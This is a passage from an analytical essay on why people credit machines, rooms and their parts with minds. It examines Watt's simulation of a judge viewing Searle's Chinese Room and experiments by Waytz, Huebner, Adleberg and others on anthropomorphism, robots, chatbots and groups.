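The processor looks nothing like a person, so physical similarity can't explain why it is attractive, and its job must matter too. Watt cites Malcolm Ashmore's story about changing behaviour, in which an owner, a cat and a catflap swap roles. In one version the owner changes how the cat behaves towards the catflap, and in another the catflap uses the cat to change how the owner behaves. The characters are the same in every version, but some versions are far more plausible than others. A part may therefore be compatible because it does something we can imagine doing.

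"Inevitably" seems too strong. The owner of the video device stops thinking of it as intelligent without attributing intelligence to the signal detector instead. Supporters of the systems reply also seem able to attribute two minds at once, since they credit the room with understanding Chinese and don't doubt that the man has his own mind. Watt gives no experiment showing that other people can't do the same.

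Identifying with something also differs from crediting it with a mind. Watt illustrates the difference with two animals from philosophy. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him, and we project human qualities onto the lion when we picture it. Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, and we try to answer by imagining ourselves in the bat's place. Watt expects identifying with an animal and crediting it with a mind to go together, and Eddy and colleagues found a strong correlation between them in people's ratings of animals. But Watt's remarks about parts and wholes are mostly about identification. The transfer claim requires a reader to credit the man in the room with more of a mind than she did before, and she can imagine being him without doing so.

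### Levels of explanation and the stranded reader

A level of explanation is a way of describing a system that leaves out the details of how it is built. We can describe a chess computer in terms of its moves, its program or its electrical currents. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called a level strong if a description of the system's structure at that level lets us predict its behaviour at the same level. He held that levels have a standing in science and aren't only in the observer's head.

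Watt thinks that in everyday judgment they largely *are* in the observer's head. When the owner of the video device reads the instructions, the device doesn't change, but the engineering description becomes stronger for her and she drops the psychological one.

Watt gives two further arguments. Evolution doesn't generally produce neatly separated levels, so the neatness probably comes from whoever is describing the organism. People can also see functionally identical systems very differently, as they do with Searle's room and Haugeland's brain. The first argument has little bearing on the room, which somebody designed. The second would hold even if the levels were real and people merely favoured different ones. But a theory of ascription requires only that the level an observer finds easiest to use depends partly on the observer. Watt doesn't need to show that levels are unreal, and says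 he isn't arguing that.

In the Chinese Room, that level is the man. But in the story he is only doing the job of an automatic system, so his own understanding isn't supposed to count. The reader can't use his mind to explain the Chinese answers, and now that she has seen the papers and rules, she finds it hard to go back to crediting the room with a mind. Watt describes readers as "stranded between the levels", unable to make sense of the system as a whole.

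The audience of a pantomime horse can credit all of the horse's mischief to the two actors inside, who really are being mischievous. Readers of the Chinese Room can't credit the understanding of Chinese to the man inside, because he doesn't know the language. If they can't see that understanding in the room as a whole either, they will probably agree with Searle that nothing in the scene understands Chinese.

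### The evidence for the structure factor

Watt admits that his model of the structure factor is "still very vague" and that there isn't much direct evidence for it. He says researchers would need to find out which kinds of knowledge about a mechanism have this effect, and how much an observer must have. He worked out the idea using his main examples, from Woolgar, Dennett and Searle, so they can't also serve as tests of it.

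The two opposing effects make the theory harder to test. If people credit a machine with less mind after looking inside, the theory can explain this by the mechanism being simple enough to follow, and if they credit it with more, by the mechanism being too complex. Unless someone sets the threshold of complexity beforehand, the theory fits either result. Watt's later formula for the structure factor uses the number of parts and their likeness to the observer, but has no separate term for how well the observer can follow the mechanism.

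He also treats the seven factors as independent, though he says this is certainly false. One interaction he mentions bears on parts and wholes. People can switch between levels depending on the context, which lets them ignore some of what they know about the inside. A surgeon might think about a patient's neurons during an operation, then chat with the patient the next morning without thinking about neurons at all. If observers can do this with a room, opening the door might lower their ratings only while they are thinking about what they saw.

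In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), Watt proposed a more direct way of studying ascription. He argued that a standard Turing test depends on the judge's everyday psychology, which is an unexamined source of bias. His inverted version puts a machine in the judge's place. To pass, the machine must distinguish people from machines about as well as a human judge does, and fail where a human judge would fail. But the judge still doesn't see what is answering, so even this test wouldn't show what happens when a judge discovers a person inside one of the machines.

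## A computer simulation of an observer judging the room

Watt also wrote a program in which a judge discovers a person inside the machine. It simulates an observer of the Chinese Room and contains no Chinese. The judge, a simulated Searle, meets a woman called Alison and a Chinese Room. He tests both, then sees a man come out of the room and go back in. Before the test, after it, and after he sees the man, the program prints whether he can take the intentional stance towards Alison and towards the room.

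Watt meant the program to describe people's judgments without copying the processes behind them, and he thought it unlikely that people have formulas like his in their heads. Still, the program makes the theory much more exact by turning similarity and structure into numbers. Anyone can then work out what follows from them, including some things Watt doesn't mention.

### How the judge picks a stance

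Each stance has a number called its energy, and the judge takes the stance with the lowest energy. Watt compares this process to a marble settling in the lowest hollow of a landscape. The code also requires this energy to be below zero; otherwise, the judge takes no stance.

Six of Watt's seven factors contribute to the energy of the intentional stance. He left out the interaction medium because he didn't know enough about its effects. He fixed context at 0.5, and each of the other factors gets a score from 0 to 1. He then rescaled the scores so that some factors count for more than others.

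| Factor | Contribution if the score is 0 | Contribution if the score is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate (is the question about beliefs or perceptions?) | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Similarity to the judge | +1 | −1 |
| Familiarity | 0 | −1 |
| Animation | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Structure | 0 | +1 |
| Context | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A negative contribution makes the simulated judge more likely to attribute a mind to an object. Structure is the only factor whose contribution rises with its score, so finding something inside an object can only make the judge less likely to attribute a mind to it.

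When the question is about beliefs, the contributions add up to a short formula:

E = 0.5 − 2s − f − a + t

Here *s* is similarity, *f* familiarity, *a* animation and *t* structure. The judge can credit the object with beliefs if E is below zero.

The energy of the physical stance depends only on the context and the predicate. For a question about beliefs it is always 2, while the energy of the intentional stance never goes above 1.5. So the two stances don't really compete over this question, although Watt's theory treats them as rivals. A judge who can't see a mind in the room doesn't switch to seeing a mechanism, but is left with no stance to take, rather like the readers Watt describes as stranded between levels.

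### Putting a number on likeness

The program needs information about how much each object looks like a person. Watt gave every object three yes-or-no features (whether it has a head, has limbs and is solid) and three measurements, with a person's height set at 1.

| Form | Head | Limbs | Solid | Width | Height | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | yes | yes | yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
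| Robot | yes | yes | yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Room | no | no | no | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron | no | no | yes | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

For the yes-or-no features, Watt chose the Rogers-Tanimoto measure, which biologists use to classify species. If two forms differ on *u* of *n* features, their similarity is (n − u)/(n + u). A person and a robot differ on none of the three features, which gives 1; a person and a neuron differ on two, which gives 0.2; and a person and a room differ on all three, which gives 0.

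He compared the measurements using the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares proportions rather than sizes. The robot's measurements are the same as the person's, so their correlation is 1. The person is much taller than wide or deep, whereas the room is a little wider and deeper than tall, so their correlation is −0.99.

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers vary together. The neuron's three measurements are equal, so the formula would divide zero by zero. The code avoids this by returning the sign of the numerator, which is zero here.

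If *b* is the measure for the yes-or-no features and *r* is the correlation, the two combine like this:

s = ((b + (1 + r)/2) / 2)²

Watt squared the result because the ratings of animals collected by Eddy and colleagues suggested that people notice small differences more in forms that are already close to human. The formula gives the robot a similarity of 1, the neuron 0.12 and the room almost exactly 0, so it rates a single brain cell as more humanlike than a room. Most of the neuron's score comes from its missing correlation, for which the formula gives half marks. If the neuron had scored as badly on proportions as the room, its similarity would be 0.01.

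Because the program ignores size, its doll, a person at one-fifth scale, scores 1. Watt admits that an exact miniature of a person shouldn't count as identical to one.

The structure score uses the same measure of similarity. The code finds everything that the judge believes is inside an object, takes the average similarity of those things to the judge, and divides the average by how many there are:

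t = average similarity of the known contents / number of known contents

An object with no known contents scores 0. An object with one man inside scores 1, the highest possible value, while an object with one neuron inside scores 0.12 and an object with ten neurons scores about 0.01. Contents count most against the whole when they are few and look human.

### Before and after the door opens

The program's printed record, or trace, shows only whether the judge could take a stance. We can work out the energies from the formulas.

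At the start, the judge can credit Alison with beliefs. She looks like him and is animate, so her energy is −2.5. He can't credit the room with beliefs, as its energy is 0.5.

He then gives both of them what Watt calls a Turing test. The test has ten rounds, each based on the false belief test that Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues used in 1985 to study whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one round, a gadget goes into a container, a doll called Sally leaves, the gadget moves to another container, and Sally comes back. The judge asks whether Sally believes the gadget is still in the first container, and compares the answer with his own.

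In the round printed in full, Alison and the room answer every question correctly. This was almost inevitable, because Watt gave them the same reasoning rules. The setup suits an experiment on form, since their behaviour is identical and only their appearance differs. But it is a weak Turing test, because the judge can always see who is answering and their appearance affects the energies.

After ten rounds of correct answers, the room's familiarity has risen to about 0.53 and its energy has fallen to −0.03. The judge can now take the intentional stance towards it. The program prints "no chinese-room does not believe", which means that the judge is prepared to credit the room with beliefs but has none on record for it. The line looks like a refusal, but the program can print it only if the judge has taken the intentional stance. When he can't take a stance, the program prints that he "cant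 take any stance".

The room only just passes. After eight rounds its energy would still have been slightly above zero. Watt says he deliberately made familiarity build up fast, because Searle supposes that the room has passed a Turing test, and a realistic test would take much longer.

The script then moves the man out of the room and back in. He was there throughout, but the judge didn't know it. The room's structure score rises from 0 to 1 and its energy rises to 0.97, so the judge can no longer take any stance towards it. The judge can take the intentional stance towards the man, whose energy is −2.63, and still towards Alison.

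Watt gave the simulated man only a human form, with no rulebook, symbols or reasoning rules, so he contributes nothing to the room's answers. The judge's change of mind therefore depends entirely on learning that something human-shaped is inside. Readers of Searle's story also learn that the answers come from a rulebook, a fact the program cannot represent.

### The three altered rooms

Watt ran three more versions, each based on a reply to Searle. In all three, the judge still ends up crediting the room, or the robot that replaces it, with a mind.

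| Run | Before the test | After the test | After seeing inside | Final verdict in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's room | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.97 | No stance |
| Hofstadter's weights | −0.50 | −1.03 | −0.53 | Intentional stance |
| Robot | −1.50 | −2.16 | −1.16 | Intentional stance |
| Ten neurons | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.02 | Intentional stance |

For the systems reply, Watt kept the room but changed the judge to represent Hofstadter, who cares less about appearance and inner workings. Watt halved the weight of structure, so the man adds only 0.5 to the energy. He also changed the similarity contribution from 1 − 2s to −2s. This removed a penalty of 1 that applied equally to everything, but left the multiplier at 2, although Watt describes the change as reducing the effect of similarity.

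The arithmetic suggests that this judge goes on crediting the room because the similarity penalty was removed, not because the structure factor is weaker, as Watt says. Removing only the penalty would have left the room at −0.03, still credited, while halving only the structure weight would have left it at 0.47, without credit. Removing the penalty also makes the judge very generous. The simulated Hofstadter can credit a marble with beliefs, since its energy is −0.75 for him, but the simulated Searle can't, since for him it is 0.26. The real Hofstadter argued that a suitably organised system could understand Chinese, which doesn't imply that he would easily see beliefs in a marble.

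The robot run keeps the same weights and changes the room's form to a robot's. The whole is then so much like a person that the judge credits it with a mind before the test begins. Finding the man adds 1 to the robot's energy, just as it did to the room's, but the robot's margin is large enough that the verdict stays the same. In section one's terms, the program shows as much inhibition in the robot as in the room, although anyone who read only the yes-or-no verdicts would conclude that the man made no difference.

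The last run represents Haugeland's brain, but the whole still has the form of a room, with only ten neurons and no demon in it. Watt argues that ten neurons are enough because even a small network can be too complex for people to predict, but his formula would give the same result for ten marbles.

In this run, the judge sees the neurons come out and go back one at a time. He stops taking the intentional stance towards the room as soon as he knows about one neuron, and takes it again when he knows about seven. The final trace even lists the room as believing that the seventh neuron is inside it.

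This is a problem for the view that Searle's room lost its credit for having a mind because the man inside has one. Here the judge finds only a mindless neuron, and the room still loses its credit. The man raises the energy about eight times as much as the neuron does, but the room had passed its test so narrowly that either increase would have made it fail.

It is also unclear how Watt produced this trace, because the code in his appendix doesn't compute the Rogers-Tanimoto measure. It subtracts the number of mismatches from the number of matches and divides by the total, which gives −1 for the room and −1/3 for the neuron. Squaring then makes the room's score positive, and the room ends up with 0.25 and the neuron with less than 0.01. With those values, one neuron could never have made the judge stop crediting the room. With the Rogers-Tanimoto measure, the judge would lose the stance at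 the first neuron but recover it at the fifth. With the simple proportion of matching features, which is 1/3 for the neuron, he would recover it at the seventh, as in the trace. Watt may have used this proportion when he ran the program. The difference doesn't affect the figures for the other three runs.

### Whether anything passes from the room to the man

In a code comment above the structure formula, Watt writes that one of the effects to capture "appears to be a transferred ascription". Watt explains that when it is difficult to ascribe mentality to the whole, we can ascribe it to the parts, provided they are compatible, and that a change of form will affect this.

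That is the transfer claim, or something very near it. But the code below the comment calculates how much the known contents should count against the whole, and the result affects only the energy of the whole, not that of the part. Also, in the comment, difficulty with the whole leads to credit for the part, whereas in the code a human-looking part makes the whole harder to credit.

The man's energy depends on his looks, his animation and the judge's familiarity with things like him, but not on the room's energy. It would have been the same −2.63 if the judge had met him in the street after the test and never learned that he had been in the room.

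The neuron run shows this even more plainly. Watt's script defines the man but never places him in the scene. The program's final query still includes him, and the judge can take the intentional stance towards him. The judge can't be crediting him with a mind as part of the room, because he isn't in it.

The judge credits the man slightly less in the room than in the robot. The man's energy is −2.63 in the room and −2.79 in the robot, and lower energy means more credit. If being unable to credit the whole made the judge credit the man more, the man would get more credit in the room, where the whole has lost its credit. He gets more in the robot because familiarity spreads to similar-looking things, so after ten successful rounds with a robot that looks like a man, the judge finds it a little easier to credit a man.

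So the program contains two separate scores that happen to fall on opposite sides of zero. The gap between them satisfies the contrast claim. Inhibition is also present, but only because Watt built it in by giving structure a positive sign. Transfer is absent. Someone who saw only the first run's final verdicts might easily think a transfer had occurred, because the room loses its credit and the man has it.

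Watt could have modelled transfer by adding to the part's energy a term that falls as the energy of the whole rises. The same man would then get more credit inside a room than inside a robot. But the simulation reproduced the verdicts he was interested in without such a term. This is probably its most useful result, because it means that people could give those verdicts without transferring anything.

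### Weights that fit opinions already known

Watt concludes that his model predicts regularities that match Searle's intuitions, and that this seems to support using the model where anthropomorphism affects everyday judgments of minds. He calls the match shallow and the factors coarse. Even so, "predicts" overstates the result, because Searle, Hofstadter and Haugeland had published their opinions more than a decade earlier and Watt offers no measurements to support his weights. If someone chooses the weights knowing which answers the model should give, getting those answers is weak evidence for the theory.

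The objection is strongest for the Hofstadter run, where Watt knew that the judge should disagree with Searle and changed the weights until he did. Any disagreement between two people could be attributed to different weights. The objection is weaker for the robot and neuron runs, because the judge keeps the weights he had in Searle's room and only the object he is judging changes. The same similarity weight also had to work in Watt's simulation of a child taking the false belief test, in which the child has to credit dolls with beliefs but not marbles or boxes. The simulated child did this correctly.

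The robot run has a different problem, which is that it gets Searle's judgment wrong. Watt named it after Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defends a version of the robot reply, but the simulated judge still has Searle's weights. The program therefore implies that Searle would go on crediting the robot with a mind after seeing the man inside, as the people who made the reply would. But Searle said he would regard it as a mechanical dummy.

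A better test is to apply the same weights to cases that Watt didn't run, such as a room with several identical men inside. The average similarity stays at 1, and the structure score is 1 divided by the number of men. Once there are about three dozen men, the score is small enough for the judge to credit the room with a mind again, but Searle didn't credit his gymnasium with one. The formula also makes it very easy to credit Block's homunculi-head with a mind, although Block meant the example to make us doubt that the whole has one.

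Adding objects to the room causes a similar problem. Watt's simulated room contains only the man, because Watt modelled the version in which the man has memorised the rulebook. We could represent the missing book and papers with the small boxes that the program uses elsewhere. Each box adds to the number of parts and lowers the average similarity, because it looks nothing like a person. With six boxes beside the man, the room's energy drops just below zero and the simulated Searle again credits the room with beliefs, although the real Searle is unlikely to have changed his mind because of six boxes.

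Both failures come from dividing by the number of parts. Watt used that number to represent complexity, but it makes any long list of contents count as complicated, even if the contents are a man and some boxes. If Watt had added Haugeland's demon, in human shape, to the ten neurons, the judge would still have credited the room with a mind, only because ten neurons outnumber one demon.

Watt also suggests that a much longer Turing test might let Searle keep crediting the room with a mind after seeing the man. That is a reasonable guess about people, but it can't happen in Watt's program, because familiarity can lower the energy by at most 1 and the man adds 1. However long the test went on, the room's energy would only return to its starting value of 0.5.

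These faults are in a formula Watt called a first approximation and don't refute his theory. People may well credit a machine with less mind after finding a person inside it, even if the effect doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of boxes. We can find the faults only because he wrote the theory as a program.

He could not have looked up the weight for structure either, because there was so little direct evidence about that factor. A later theory, set out in *On seeing human* (2007), explains anthropomorphism by how readily knowledge about people comes to mind, how much the observer wants to understand the thing's behaviour, and how much she wants company. None of the three measures what she has found inside the thing. In 2010, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues still described the causes of anthropomorphism as "poorly understood and rarely investigated" in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*.

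To set the structure weight from evidence, researchers would need people to give ratings on a scale before and after looking inside. Yes-or-no answers make it seem that the man in the robot has no effect and that a single neuron matters as much as a man.

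## Experiments on knowing what is inside a machine or a body

One part of Watt's formula did come from measurements. He squared the similarity score because of a 1993 study in which the psychologists Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli had students rate thirty animals, from human beings down to worms. The students judged how similar each animal was to themselves and also rated four other things:

- how far it experiences the world as they do
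- whether it can tell its own reflection from another animal
- whether it could trick a rival into looking for food in the wrong place
- whether it could tell being kicked from being tripped over

All four ratings rose with similarity. The rating for shared experience stayed slightly below the other three, which Watt took as a sign that people find it harder to ascribe consciousness than to ascribe thought. According to *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, the students were American and ranked primates next after humans, then dogs, then cats. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) list several other studies in which people credited animals with more mental states the more the animals resembled humans.

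The cause of the pattern is less clear. A student may rate dogs as similar to herself because she already thinks they are clever and loyal, and her similarity rating would then partly measure what it is supposed to explain. Animals that look like us also tend to have brains like ours and to behave more as we do, so students who judged the animals' minds accurately would have given much the same ratings as students who went by looks alone.

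Eddy and colleagues thought familiarity mattered too, because people form bonds with dogs and cats. *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* reports a survey with more mixed results. People with more exposure to monkeys were more likely to say that monkeys can deceive others and tell good from evil, but less likely to say that monkeys feel pain. People with more "urban" experience of animals were more likely to say that monkeys feel pain. These answers don't fit Watt's program very well, because its single familiarity score makes every kind of belief easier to ascribe.

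*Anthropomorphism in Human–Animal Interactions* raises a more basic objection, that such questionnaires measure a culture's conception of animals and have little to do with how people respond to an animal in front of them. A survey about thinking rooms would have the same problem, since someone who gives "a room" a zero on paper might feel differently after talking with one for an hour.

The students in the 1993 study rated only whole animals. A student who thought a dog could tell a kick from a stumble was never asked whether the dog or its brain noticed the difference. The ratings therefore can't test the contrast, inhibition or transfer claim. They make it plausible, but do not show, that a part is easier to credit with a mind if it resembles the observer.

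### Machines that are hard to predict

According to Watt, the owner of a gadget stops thinking of it as clever once she has a better way to predict it. Waytz and colleagues tested the complementary idea that people credit a thing with more mind when they can't predict it. They proposed that seeing a humanlike mind in something helps satisfy effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings.

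They began by asking students about their own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among another 63 students, the correlation between how often the computer went wrong and how much it seemed to have beliefs and desires was 0.34. But breakdowns are annoying, and they may happen more often to old computers or to people who know little about computers.

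Waytz and colleagues ran four experiments in which they changed how predictable a machine seemed, or how much people wanted to predict it. In three, they measured how much of a mind people saw in the machine by averaging answers to questions about qualities such as intentions, consciousness and emotions. In the other, which used a brain scanner, they asked only whether each gadget had a mind of its own.

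| Participants | What differed | Scale | Average mind rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 people reading about gadgets | Predictable or unpredictable gadgets | 1 to 7 | Predictable 1.69, unpredictable 2.02 |
| 23 people in a brain scanner | Predictable or unpredictable gadgets | 1 to 5 | Predictable 1.58, unpredictable 2.73 |
| 55 museum visitors questioning a robot | How often the robot answered yes | 1 to 5 | Mostly no 1.26, mostly yes 1.57, half and half 1.87 |
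| 63 people watching videos of a robot | Whether they earned money by predicting it | 1 to 7 | No predictions 1.65, paid predictions 2.20 |

One of the gadgets was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other. The instructions told everyone to take the questions about minds literally. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so general approval doesn't explain why they credited those gadgets with minds.

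The effect on the mind ratings is smaller than the published effect size suggests. Waytz and colleagues report an effect size of 1.03, which would usually mean that the two averages are about one standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary) apart. But the averages differ by 0.33 and the standard deviations are 1.15 and 0.86, so the gap is about a third of a standard deviation. They may have calculated the effect size differently because the same people rated both kinds of gadget.

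Clocky's two descriptions also differ in more than predictability. The predictable version mentions programming and puts the owner in charge. People who read it may have seen less of a mind in Clocky for either of those reasons, rather than because they knew what it would do.

Participants in the scanner showed more activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex when they rated the unpredictable gadgets. This region, behind the forehead, is active when people think about each other's minds. Waytz and colleagues think this makes it less likely that participants were using "a mind of its own" just as a figure of speech. They acknowledge that the region has other functions, including processing rewards, but it was active together with other regions involved in thinking about people. Four of the 23 participants still gave every gadget the lowest possible rating.

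The museum visitors asked what they thought was the operating system of a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. The answers were random, with yes given two, five or eight times. Visitors credited Asimo with more mind when the answers were evenly mixed than when they were mostly no, but the difference between evenly mixed and mostly yes wasn't statistically significant. Waytz and colleagues write that visitors found the evenly mixed answers more predictable, which would count against their theory. This is presumably a slip, because their own averages show that visitors found those answers less predictable.

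In the video experiment, all participants saw a robot called R1 behave identically in tasks such as clearing dishes and picking up blocks. Each video stopped before the end, and some participants had to predict the ending, earning a dollar for each correct answer. They credited R1 with somewhat more mind than participants who only watched, so what an observer wants from a machine seems to affect how much of a mind she sees in it. But they also rated the robot a little higher on ordinary qualities such as efficiency, so the experiment didn't establish that the money affected judgments about minds in particular.

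Waytz and colleagues also tested the reverse. They showed 42 people a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, and told them to think of two of these in human terms and the other two as a behaviourist would. People felt slightly better able to understand and predict the things they thought of in human terms. The researchers did not check whether people's predictions were accurate.

None of these participants looked inside a machine or rated one of its parts, so the results can't support inhibition or transfer. They do suggest that the rulebook alone might lower people's opinion of the Chinese Room by making its answers less mysterious.

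The machines were also very simple. A robot that says yes or no at random is far from passing a Turing test, and outside the scanner the average mind rating never rose above 2.2. Most participants seem to have thought that even an unpredictable machine had very little mind.

### A human brain in a robot's body

In two experiments published in 2010, the philosopher Bryce Huebner directly varied what was inside a body. Each participant judged one of four versions of a character called David, who had either a human or a robot body, with either a human brain or a computer processor inside it. In the first experiment, 95 people rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that David had beliefs, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, and that he felt pain. In the second, 109 people did the same for belief and emotion.

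When people judged belief, Huebner found no statistically significant difference between the four versions in either experiment. When they judged pain or emotion, the version with a human body and a human brain got more agreement than most of the others. The table gives the p-value for each comparison with that version. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if people really judged both versions alike. Psychologists usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

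| Version of David | Pain | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Human body, processor inside | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Robot body, human brain inside | 0.027 | Not significant |
| Robot body, processor inside | Below 0.001 | 0.004 |

People were less willing to say that David felt pain or emotion when his human body contained a processor instead of a brain. This is fairly direct evidence that what people know about the inside of a thing affects what they ascribe to it, as Watt's structure factor requires. David had the same kind of body in both versions, and the version with a processor didn't contain another person to whom people could ascribe the feelings instead.

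The body made a difference too. Participants were less willing to attribute pain to a robot with a human brain than to a human with a human brain, and not significantly more willing to attribute it to that robot than to one with a processor. For emotion, though, Huebner found no significant difference between the robot with a brain and the ordinary human.

Many people took opposite views on whether David felt pain, though an average near the middle of the scale could easily give the impression that everyone was unsure. Of the 25 people who judged a human body with a processor, 11 agreed that David felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. Of the 23 who judged a robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither.

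Huebner took his results to mean that people ordinarily accept that almost anything with the right organisation can have beliefs, but are more selective about what can have feelings. A journal referee objected that this went beyond the data, and Huebner replied by citing other studies in which people ascribed beliefs to robots, animals and supernatural beings.

To show that what is inside David matters more for feeling than for belief, the differences between the versions of him must be reliably larger for feeling. Finding a significant difference for one and not the other isn't enough. Huebner tested whether the differences were larger for feeling, and the result was not significant for either pain (p = 0.130) or emotion (p = 0.159). With only about 25 people judging each version, he could have missed a real effect on belief, or a real difference between belief and feeling.

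Huebner's experiments don't clearly test transferred ascription, even though a human brain in a robot is a promising place to put the mind. Participants judged only David, and it isn't clear what "David" refers to when a human brain is in a robot's body. Some may have thought of David as the robot. Others may have thought of him as a person who had lost his old body, in which case they were already judging the brain, or something close to it.

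To tell these readings apart, an experimenter would have to ask separately whether the robot feels pain and whether the brain does. If people ascribed more pain to the brain than to the robot, that would support the contrast claim. If people ascribed more pain to a brain in a steel box than to the same brain in a lifelike robot, with the brain getting the same signals in both cases, that might be evidence for transfer.

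A brain is also a different kind of part from the man in the Chinese Room. People know that brains are connected to minds, so finding one inside a robot might make them more willing to credit the robot with a mind. Huebner's results can't show whether people would credit the robot with less of a mind if they found a whole person inside.

Other studies have found a similar pattern for feelings. The philosopher Justin Sytsma asked people to explain why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, and they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or not biological. McLaughlin and Rose (2018) found in *On the Matter of Robot Minds* that lay people largely reject the idea that silicon-based robots would have the sensations they attribute to biological beings.

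Sytsma and Edouard Machery also found that people without training in philosophy tend to say that a simple robot can see red, whereas philosophers find this odd. So we shouldn't assume that the philosophers who have argued about the Chinese Room since 1980 react to it as other readers would.

### What a description does to the reader

Huebner suspected that people find the Chinese Room appealing because of a failure of imagination, since Searle's story doesn't make clear enough how closely the system's organisation could match a person's. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, attributes the appeal to how the story describes the room. Leibniz's mill, Block's homunculi-head and the Chinese Room all explain a system's behaviour by what its physical parts do. Adleberg argues that readers who understand a system this way are unlikely to see it as an agent, and that people who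 don't see something as an agent won't be inclined to think it is conscious.

She takes the link between agency and consciousness from a theory by Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols. They think a few simple cues, such as eyes, movement, and behavior with no obvious physical cause, lead people to expect a thing to pursue goals and to credit it with desires and intentions.

The room has no eyes and doesn't move. Its answers might still be a cue, but Searle explains at once how the man produces them. He describes the man as someone who speaks English and gets good at his job, although he could have described him as a mass of neurons and muscles. Adleberg's theory therefore suggests that the man and the room seem different because Searle tells the reader about the man's abilities and the room's parts. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the story so that the man's nerve cells fire and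 his muscles contract while the room reads questions and considers its replies.

Adleberg relies on studies of how people see moving shapes, a 2007 study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, and a 2006 brain-scanning study by Jack and colleagues. She ran no experiment of her own. These studies make her account of the Chinese Room more plausible, but they used other tasks. They don't test predictions about what lay readers would say about the room, or whether different wording would change their answers.

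One of her examples suggests that the order in which people learn things matters. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it into an exact physical copy of him, the Swampman. His friends meet the Swampman, notice nothing unusual and treat it as Davidson. But readers already think of it as a collection of particles, so Adleberg expects them to find it harder to see the Swampman as conscious afterwards.

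The people outside the Chinese Room are in the friends' position, while Searle's readers learn about the rulebook before they see any answers. Experimenters could test how much this order matters by having some volunteers talk to the room before reading about the rulebook and others after. If Adleberg is right about order, those who talked to the room first should credit it with more of a mind, even though both groups end up knowing the same facts.

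Her explanation also works without the man, whereas zinbiel's implies that his presence makes people less likely to credit the room with a mind. Comparing a version of the story that has the man with one that has a rack of relays instead could help decide between them, if both described the mechanism in equal detail.

Adleberg concludes that we shouldn't trust these reactions, because whether someone describes a system mechanically is irrelevant to whether it is conscious. She compares the reactions to the harsher moral judgments people made in one study when there was a foul smell. The comparison isn't quite fair, because readers learn something about a machine from a description of its workings, while a foul smell carries no information about the conduct people are judging. If Block is right about his lookup table, what readers learn can even be relevant to whether the machine is intelligent.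 But Adleberg is right that a description can have an effect beyond the facts it contains, and the version of the story with the man's nerve cells would help show how large that effect is.

### Changing how people think of a chatbot

Experimenters can now ask people about real machines that hold conversations, rather than imagined ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) examines how people think about large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. One group watched a video presenting the models as companions, and the researchers compared its answers with those of three other groups, including people who had watched no video.

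Across all groups, people rated the models an average of 4.60 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones. People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the others for cognitive and emotional capacities, but not for physiological ones. The other groups gave similar ratings to one another, so simply watching a video wasn't enough to change people's ratings.

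The companion video changed how much of a mind people saw in the models, even though the models were the same whichever video people had seen. Similarly, if people rate a chatbot as having less of a mind after learning how it works, the cause might be the facts about the mechanism or a presentation that makes the chatbot sound like a piece of equipment. Comparing two explanations with the same technical content, one in a friendly tone and one in a dry one, would help to separate these effects.

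The researchers asked only about whole models. Their results show that presentation can change how much mind people ascribe to a whole, but not whether people would then credit a part with more mind. People who learn how a language model works would not usually find a part they were inclined to credit with a mind. They would find a very large number of numerical settings, none of which looks or acts like a person.

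A hidden human operator would be a much better candidate. Suppose the customers of a chatbot discover that a clerk has been typing all its replies. They will probably stop crediting the chatbot with understanding and credit the clerk instead. Their ratings would fall for the chatbot and rise for the clerk, which looks exactly like a transfer, but only because the customers have found out who wrote the replies. If the clerk understood the conversation, they are right to credit her.

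To put customers in the position of Searle's readers, the experimenters would need a clerk who, like the man in the room, doesn't know the language of the replies. Customers would have to rate both her and the chatbot. If they began to suspect that she understood a little of the language, their suspicion would be much harder to explain as the correction of a mistake.

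## Experiments on groups and their members

In the experiments on gadgets and robots, people were asked to judge whole machines or bodies, but not their parts. Groups are easier to study because most people already know what a baseball team and a player are, so they can rate the mind of each without first reading a strange story.

People talk as if groups had minds, saying that a government intends something or that a team hates its rivals, though they disagree about how literally to take this. Justice Stevens, dissenting in a 2010 US Supreme Court case about corporate money in election campaigns, wrote that corporations have "no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires".

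### The trade-off

In 2012 the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young published four studies of how people divide attributions of mind between groups and their members. Waytz had also worked on the experiments with the alarm clock and the museum robot.

In the first study, 24 people rated 20 groups, including McDonald's, the New York Yankees, the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users, on scales from 1 to 7. They first rated how much each group had "a mind of its own", meaning that it could make plans, have intentions and think for itself. They then rated how much its average member had a mind of his or her own, and finally how cohesive the group was. A group is cohesive if its members are alike, closely tied to one another and likely to share the same fate.

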